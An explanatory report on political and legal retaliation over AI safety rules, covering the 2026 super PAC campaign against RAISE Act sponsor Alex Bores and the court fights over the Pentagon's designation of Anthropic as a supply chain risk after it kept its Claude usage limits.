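The campaign against Alex Bores is one of the clearest real-world cases of people paying to harm someone over AI safety rules. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former engineer, was the lead sponsor of a state AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in 2026, a group funded mainly by technology investors and the president of OpenAI spent more than $8 million on advertising against him. He lost the Democratic primary, even though AI safety groups had spent more than twice as much to support him.

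### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies only to the largest AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), each company must publish a yearly framework explaining how it assesses risks, deals with safety threats and complies with national and international standards. It must also disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements.

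Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes originally wanted a fine of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. They reduced these to $1 million and $3 million to bring the law closer to California's. A $1 million fine is trivial for companies of this size, so the law now relies mostly on their embarrassment at having to disclose problems. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores describes a clash with her office before the signing.

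### Leading the Future and its first target

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million and backing from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group later said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of the year, according to NOTUS. That total includes money raised by nonprofits, at least one of which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

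The super PAC itself had reported raising $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that four people gave nearly all of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Headlines that describe the campaign as OpenAI's are not quite right, because OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity".

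On 16 November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, Bores learned that Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target and would spend "millions" to defeat him. Three weeks later the group raised the figure to at least $10 million.

The super PAC spent the money through Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races. Think Big's advertisements focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Mailings and text messages urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. City & State (2026) reported that his time at Palantir overlapped with an ICE contract. Bores says he never worked on that contract and left Palantir because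 of its work for ICE, though that work had become controversial well before he left.

Leading the Future had planned from the start to campaign on whatever would move voters, even if that meant not mentioning AI. It had good reason to avoid the subject in New York, where 84% of respondents in a June 2025 poll supported the RAISE Act. One of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, so the group probably wasn't motivated by disapproval of the company. Voters learned little about the dispute over AI from the advertisements, but other politicians knew that the dispute was the reason for the spending.

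### Spending on both sides

Super PACs have to report large expenditures within a day or two, so their filings show how the spending grew.

| | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $1.95 million | $0.60 million |
| 4 June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million |
| Primary, 23 June | Over $8 million | Over $19 million |
| Filings up to 1 December | $8.16 million | About $20.8 million |

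Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that the group had spent $1.22 million against Bores by 14 February. Five days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported an initial $450,000 spent in his favour by the Democratic arm of Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation.

That arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, became his largest backer, but it spent most of its money in the last two weeks before the primary. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) gives a running total of $3.9 million on 10 June, and Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts the total above $13 million by primary night. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, added $3.3 million. DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people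 with links to the AI safety movement, added $2.5 million.

The final total against Bores, from Transformer's *Think Big* page, fell short of the $10 million pledge. On the other side, Transformer's tracker later put Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending at $15.03 million, presumably because some late expenditures appeared in filings after the primary. Adding the June figures for the other two groups gives about $20.8 million.

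Press accounts differ partly because they count different things at different times:

- **$7 million or more against Bores** was a running total from before the primary, as in Newsday. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, still gave a figure of more than $7.6 million in September.
- **$10 million for Bores** counts only Public First Action's network and leaves out the last days of the campaign.
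- **$27 million** is the total from AI groups on both sides. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, splits it into $19 million for Bores and $8 million against.
- **Over $40 million** is Gioino's figure for all outside money. Most of the difference from $27 million is the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent on Bores's opponent Micah Lasher, as reported in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

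Leading the Future said on the day of the primary that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million. That is close to the total in the later filings, but Anthropic's part in it is hard to establish.

### Did Anthropic pay for the support?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation put vast resources into politics. Most journalists assumed the money would pay for election advertising.

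Anthropic had restricted how the donation could be used. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a spokesperson disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic later gave another $20 million and said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

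Jobs and Democracy PAC still received about $15.4 million from Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. If Anthropic kept to its restriction, that money came from someone else. But Anthropic's donations may have helped indirectly. Tax rules are usually understood to require a nonprofit of this kind to spend less than half its money on elections, so $40 million for public education allows it to spend more of other donors' money on candidates.

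Some of the money came from people at Anthropic. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a related super PAC that transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June. According to Transformer's tracker, one Anthropic employee gave $290,000 of the $402,510 that DREAM NYC had raised by the end of March.

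### Leading the Future's case

In its statement to Janssen, Leading the Future called any claim that it opposes regulation "flat wrong". Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told the Los Angeles Times that it supports "a smart national regulatory framework for AI" that creates American jobs and wins the race with China. He said it wanted to protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers".

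The argument against state-by-state rules is serious. A developer usually sells the same model throughout the country, so a strict state can effectively set the rules for people who can't vote in its elections. If many states act, companies must also comply with different definitions and deadlines, which is hardest for small companies. People who think this would help China overtake the United States would see the spending against Bores as defending the common good. President Trump made similar arguments in an executive order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

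But the RAISE Act is a weak example of this problem, because it exempts smaller companies and its sponsors had brought it closer to California's law. The two sides also disagree less about national rules than their advertising budgets suggest. Both support a federal law, but Public First Action wants state laws to stay in force until the federal one is strong enough to replace them. If Congress passes nothing, blocking state laws leaves developers with very few rules, and Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of privately wanting that outcome.

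Leading the Future also says that Anthropic and its allies started the spending war, but in this race Think Big had spent over $1 million before Public First Action's network announced its first payment. The claim is more plausible for the wider conflict. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws and might never have existed without that support.

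### An example to other legislators

Bores argues that the attacks were really meant as a message to other politicians. He writes that the founders of Leading the Future said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. In his view, his defeat would lead legislators across the country to avoid the subject of AI, while a win would show them that they could survive this kind of spending. He also says that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI, though he doesn't name the leaders.

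This reading is plausible because the same method had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, its super PAC Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both lost. Andreessen and Horowitz are among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, also works for Fairshake. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that politicians in both parties feared a repeat.

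Making an example of one candidate also saves money, because fighting a separate bill in every state would cost far more than $8 million. One well-publicised defeat might lead many other legislators to drop their bills before anyone spends against them, much as students in some of the 16 cities gave less before anyone had fined them.

But other politicians also saw how much support Bores received. Kovacevich thinks Public First Action wanted to show them that it will help anyone who leads on AI regulation. That would be hard to do for everyone, so a state legislator considering a similar bill can't assume that donors will provide $19 million, and may give more weight to the attacks than to the support.

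Early signs of deterrence were mixed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs and won his race on the same day. But politicians who avoided the subject out of fear would not show up in these results. A better test would compare how many legislators introduced AI safety bills before and after November 2025, and check whether those with little money of their own were more likely to stop.

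### Did the spending cause the defeat?

Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reports that Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.8%.

Bores had been an underdog from the start. Lasher was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and both Nadler and Hochul supported him. When Leading the Future entered the race in November, prices on the prediction market Kalshi implied a 10% chance of winning for Bores and 61% for Lasher. On the day before the election, the figures were 31% and 68%. The attacks didn't ruin Bores's chances and may have improved them.

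Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in showing that the strategy backfired, but Leading the Future set out its general aims in a statement after the primary and didn't claim credit for defeating Bores.

The polls can't separate the effects of the two campaigns. In March, a poll from Public First Action put Bores first with 20%, while one from Leading the Future gave him 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A poll for another candidate, George Conway, also gave him 11%. Independent polling had him nine points behind in April. Polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, and some put him ahead. His position improved while both sides were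 increasing their spending, and the attacks also gave him free publicity.

His supporters then spent about another $14 million in the last three weeks, while his opponents spent about another $4 million, and he still lost by four points. The late money either had little effect or prevented a larger defeat. Advertising also tends to have less effect as the same voters see more of it, so his supporters' spending advantage in June may not have made up for being outspent in February.

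The effect of the attacks on the result depends on how much of Bores's support would have existed without them. If he had kept the $19 million and faced no negative advertising, he might well have won, since he lost by only four points. But much of that money came in response to the attacks, and without either campaign he would probably have remained a little-known assemblyman running against the favourite.

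Whatever its effect on votes, the spending against Bores failed badly as a punishment meant to reduce his resources. Each dollar spent against him was followed by about $2.50 in his favour. In the 16-city experiment, by contrast, each token spent on fining someone took three tokens from the target.

The two networks' overall records are weak evidence of their influence, because both mostly supported incumbents, who usually win anyway. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, and Bores was the only loser among Public First Action's candidates in 11 races.

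### Applying the four tests

Bores may not have sacrificed anything for others' benefit. He took a political risk by sponsoring the law, but companies bear the cost of complying with it, and a bill with 84% support may win its sponsor more votes than it loses. The attack on him can't count as the sacrifice, because then anyone who was attacked would qualify as a contributor. Since his law binds others, spending against him is closer to counter-punishment than to antisocial punishment, although the spending began before the state had fined anyone under the law.

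The punishers paid for the campaign, but if it discouraged legislators from regulating AI, every large developer would benefit, including those that gave nothing. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft relied on their ordinary corporate committees, which give to both parties, while Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs, mainly on state races. This is partly the second-order free-riding that the evolutionary models predict. Andreessen Horowitz may have been more willing to pay because it has invested in many AI companies and would receive more of the benefit than any one of them. Many of those companies are too small for the RAISE Act to cover, so the firm was probably worried about what other legislators would do next.

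There is strong evidence that the attack was a response to his legislation. Leading the Future named Bores as a target after the legislature had passed his bill, and he is the only candidate it has opposed. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* page attributes all $8.2 million of the network's opposition spending to his race. But the group did not oppose Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. It seems to have targeted Bores not just for supporting the RAISE Act but for leading on the issue, and perhaps because it expected him to be unusually effective in Congress.

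It is harder to judge whether the attack went beyond ordinary competition. Running advertisements against a candidate is legal and common in American politics, and the voters made the final decision. Since only one candidate can win, helping Lasher would have hurt Bores too. But Think Big spent nothing to promote another candidate, and Lasher, the favourite, had already publicly supported the law, so replacing Bores with him would have done little to change that seat's vote in Congress. The campaign could have benefited Think Big only by keeping a particularly capable opponent out or by frightening others, and both required harming Bores.

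### The money for Bores

The support for Bores was partly a reaction to the attacks. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found Public First, told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future was "the forcing function". But supporting Bores was different from punishing his attackers, because Andreessen and the Brockmans lost nothing from the advertisements for him, except perhaps some of the value of what they had already spent. The equivalent in the token game would be other players giving A tokens to make up for a fine, which the rules of the 16-city experiment didn't allow.

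Some of the spending may also have been motivated by rivalry between companies. A safety law costs a developer less if it already does most of what the law requires, so the RAISE Act might help Anthropic gain on less careful competitors even though it applies to Anthropic too. Headlines about a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI support this interpretation, and it can't be ruled out while most of the original donors remain unknown.

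The donations that are public mostly look like ordinary support. Larsen's fortune comes from cryptocurrency. By early June, according to Transformer's tracker, Anthropic employees had given $186,000 directly to Bores's campaign, Google employees $73,800, and OpenAI employees $57,500. The OpenAI employees were supporting a candidate whom their own company's president was paying to defeat. Agreement with Bores about AI safety would explain this much better than a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI.

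## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The administration also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California has since found that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements, while an appeals court in Washington has found that the Pentagon lawfully excluded a product it could not rely on.

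Anthropic's limits apply only to its own models, unlike the RAISE Act, which binds all the largest AI companies. But the limits still restrict what Anthropic's customers can do with those models, and Pentagon leaders saw them as a private company's attempt to control the armed forces.

### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for instance. But the military policy always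 prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

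Amodei explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

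The Pentagon held that the law already determines what the military may do and that suppliers should not add their own prohibitions. Planners also need to know in advance what a system will do in combat, and a commander under missile attack could hardly wait for a supplier's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

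On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

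### Two posts and two designations

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

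On 3 March, the Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A supply chain risk is, roughly, the danger that someone will use a supplier's product to spy on government systems or stop them working. One designation relied on Section 3252, which Congress wrote for defence procurement and sensitive military systems. The other relied on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains, challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

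| Measure | What it barred | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Northern District of California | Unlawful |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Military contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Northern District of California | Unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Northern District of California | Unlawful |
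| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | D.C. Circuit | Upheld |

Hegseth's order to contractors was the most unusual of the four. Taken literally, it barred a company selling boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers soon narrowed it, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a Mondaq summary of the March hearing. They later conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to issue the order, but he never withdrew it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

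The measures affected Anthropic's business before any court had ruled. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though its revenue kept growing after Lin suspended three of them on 26 March.

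The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the remaining one in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the financial risk to one company was "relatively contained" and that judges should be reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

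Retaliation has a narrower meaning in First Amendment law than in ordinary speech. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Punishing a company for keeping a safety limit is retaliation in the everyday sense, but under this test it is illegal only if the government was reacting to what the company said.

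On 27 August, Lin ruled that Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation all met the legal test. She relied partly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

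The timing also looked suspicious to Lin. The Pentagon had worked with the two limits for two years without describing them as a security risk, and it first mentioned a possible designation after the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media the day after Amodei's statement, before officials had begun the required assessment. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic.

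Other conduct suggested that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that they were "very close here". The government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity and other sensitive work.

The technical argument for the designation also failed in court. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are equally opaque. Their only remaining argument was that the government could no longer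 trust the company.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In her view, Congress was concerned with secret attacks, not with a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found that the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a brief delay.

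She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She also rejected the company's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin's finding about motive is persuasive for the order to contractors, which did nothing to make the Pentagon's own systems safer, but weaker for the decision to drop Claude. Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February was about the contract term, and he made it two days before Amodei publicly refused, though newspapers had been covering the dispute since January. Lin interpreted the officials' complaint that Anthropic was trying to "strong-arm" the military as an objection to public pressure. But Trump, in his post, accused the company of trying to force the Pentagon to obey Anthropic's terms of service, which sounds at least as much like a complaint about the contract.

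### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how it is designed or works. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks manipulates it, whatever the trainer's reasons. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

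The Pentagon could therefore exclude Claude if it reasonably feared that the model might not follow instructions. MeriTalk quotes the majority's example of a critical defence system that might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained its restrictions into Claude. The judges noted that such restrictions had already blocked government users' requests. They also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

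Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and found them unimpressive. The blocked tasks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked about the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it. Neither incident involved a military version of Claude refusing a lawful order.

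Katsas was more concerned about future models. At the hearing in May, he said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If so, Claude's good record offers only limited reassurance. The Pentagon can test each new version before deploying it, but no test can cover every situation that might arise in a war.

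Anthropic objected that this was a new justification. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes the company's argument that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic held a veto over deployed models and now relied on a fear of hidden limits in later models. The objection is fair, though the new concern is more reasonable than the old one. Any supplier could secretly restrict its model, but Anthropic had told the Pentagon which lawful uses it considered unacceptable. However, knowing those uses also makes it easier to test for such restrictions or to keep Claude out of the relevant systems.

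The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" with Claude, because reviewing every system separately would have been slow and expensive, with uncertain results. The judges held that Anthropic's chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. They rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

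### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. Because the list also includes sabotage and malicious acts, she thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion or deception. Under her reading, a supplier that openly announces its restrictions would fall outside the law. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

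She was more concerned that the government could use the ruling against any supplier whose contract terms it dislikes. The supplier would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk being officially designated a threat to national security. The problem also seems to extend beyond AI safety. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggest that a software company could qualify for the designation simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

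Supporters of the Pentagon think such worries miss what is different about military AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks it can't sell the military a critical tool and keep a say in how the military uses it.

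That is a strong argument for replacing Claude in weapons and command systems, but it barely applies to accounting software and doesn't apply to contractors' work for other customers.

### How the courts reached opposite findings on motive

Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which implies hostile intent, and Lin found no basis for attributing such intent to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that conclusion, but it held that Section 4713 did not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's good faith was not a defense under that section.

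The courts disagreed mainly about the government's motive. Lin found that officials were punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to a refusal. They differed partly because they were judging different acts. Lin assessed three measures together, including two hostile social media posts and an order that even the government's lawyers would not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower designation that excluded Claude only from the Pentagon's systems and contract work. Officials may have had an ordinary reason to stop using Anthropic's product, even if they acted out of anger when they told contractors to boycott the company.

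The two courts also considered different evidence and approached it differently. When deciding the constitutional claims, Lin could consider sworn statements from outside the Pentagon's file, including an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting with Hegseth. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the Pentagon's decision directly, and its majority was reluctant to question a security judgment. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao had asked at the hearing whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision to reduce risk.

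Both courts relied on timing but focused on different events. Lin noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the limits for two years and imposed penalties only when the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon kept pursuing a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The public argument and the contract deadline came within days of each other, so timing alone can't show which of them prompted the penalties.

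Both courts may have been partly right. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, and anger at the publicity helps explain why the government went far beyond replacing it. Lin thought the Pentagon might have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after publicly punishing the company.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which a three-judge panel had decided. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

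On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with how widely the majority's definition could apply, though the full court may prefer to wait until the Pentagon uses the law against another company.

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this forecast on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

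In the meantime, the Section 4713 designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to keep complying with it. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear whether that includes a payroll system used by staff who work on the contract. Some may find it easier to remove Anthropic's products altogether, which would give a narrow and lawful rule some of the effect of the broad one that Lin struck down.

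### Applying the four tests

Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and a good deal of other business to keep limits that at least partly benefit others. The surveillance limit protects people who are not its customers. The weapons limit is less clearly a sacrifice, because a company also protects itself when it refuses to sell a product for a task the product can't yet do reliably. The limits may also help Anthropic's reputation, as Hegseth implied when he accused it of virtue-signalling. He and Trump would deny that the company was contributing to a common good, since they thought its limits put soldiers' lives at risk.

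The comparison with the laboratory game is imperfect here, because the Pentagon is a customer, not a competing AI developer. The unconstrained actors are developers that accept "all lawful uses". They stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, and according to a later summary on Mondaq, competitors moved quickly to take its place. But the court record contains no sign that they arranged the exclusion. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did technology trade associations. In all, 15 outside briefs supported the company.

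By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had praised three days earlier, and it ordered staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days. Trade associations reported that contracts had been terminated and that their members would have to redesign products. The officials who made the decision did not bear these losses themselves, so punishment was less of a sacrifice for them than it is for a student with 20 tokens. They could also hope to benefit from it themselves. If Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have had Claude without limits, and other suppliers might have concluded that it was unwise to ask for any.

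Under either court's account, the measures were a response to Anthropic's limits. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the Pentagon excluded the company because it would not drop those limits, which directly meets this test. If Lin is right, the government was punishing the company for defending them in public, which is slightly less direct. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is therefore the clearer evidence, although Anthropic lost there and won before Lin. Hegseth also told the company that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon did not threaten those suppliers with a designation.

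Whether the government did more than refuse to do business with Anthropic depends on the measure. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to refuse Anthropic's terms, end its contract and buy from someone else. The Section 4713 designation is close to an ordinary refusal to buy, because a buyer can reasonably specify what goes into its purchases, just as a restaurant can tell its suppliers not to use peanuts. But it also attached an official security warning to a company that had openly stated its terms.

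Trump's order went further because it covered agencies with no role in national security, some of which had their own agreements to use Claude. Those agencies lost Claude over a dispute about weapons and surveillance that was unrelated to their work. The government was still declining to buy a product, though on a scale no private customer could match.

Hegseth ordered contractors to stop buying from Anthropic even for purposes unrelated to the Pentagon, which is different from the Pentagon itself refusing to buy. The order could help the government only by hurting Anthropic or frightening other suppliers. Lin called it a "secondary boycott" and distinguished the government's power as a party to a contract from its power to regulate everyone else, which is much the same distinction this test makes. Of the four measures, this order best fits the definition of antisocial punishment, and the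 D.C. Circuit's decision does nothing to justify it.

The lawful designation may still be the more effective deterrent. Courts can block an order that has no legal basis, as Lin did within a month. But a supplier that wants to keep a safety limit in a Pentagon contract now has to consider that the government can lawfully designate it a security risk for doing so, even if the supplier acts in good faith.

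## Trade and funding threats against governments that regulate AI

The US government has also put pressure on other governments over their technology rules. In July 2026, a day after the European Commission fined Google €890 million, President Trump promised an investigation that could lead to tariffs on European goods. Four months later, his administration had not opened the investigation. The fine concerned competition, not AI safety, and American pressure on Europe's AI rules has been milder. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump also threatened to sue US states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them.

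### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden or restrict US commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes the steps:

1. **Opening.** A company or other interested party petitions USTR, which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also start a case itself. Either way, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
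2. **Talks.** USTR asks the foreign government for consultations.
3. **Evidence.** The public can comment and ask for a hearing, and a committee of officials from several agencies recommends what to do.
4. **Finding.** USTR normally has 12 months to decide whether the practice meets the legal test. It must act against a practice that breaks a trade agreement or is "unjustifiable", and it may act against one that is "unreasonable or discriminatory".
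5. **Action.** USTR proposes tariffs or other measures, takes comments on them and then imposes them. It can also settle for an agreement in which the other government changes its conduct or pays compensation.

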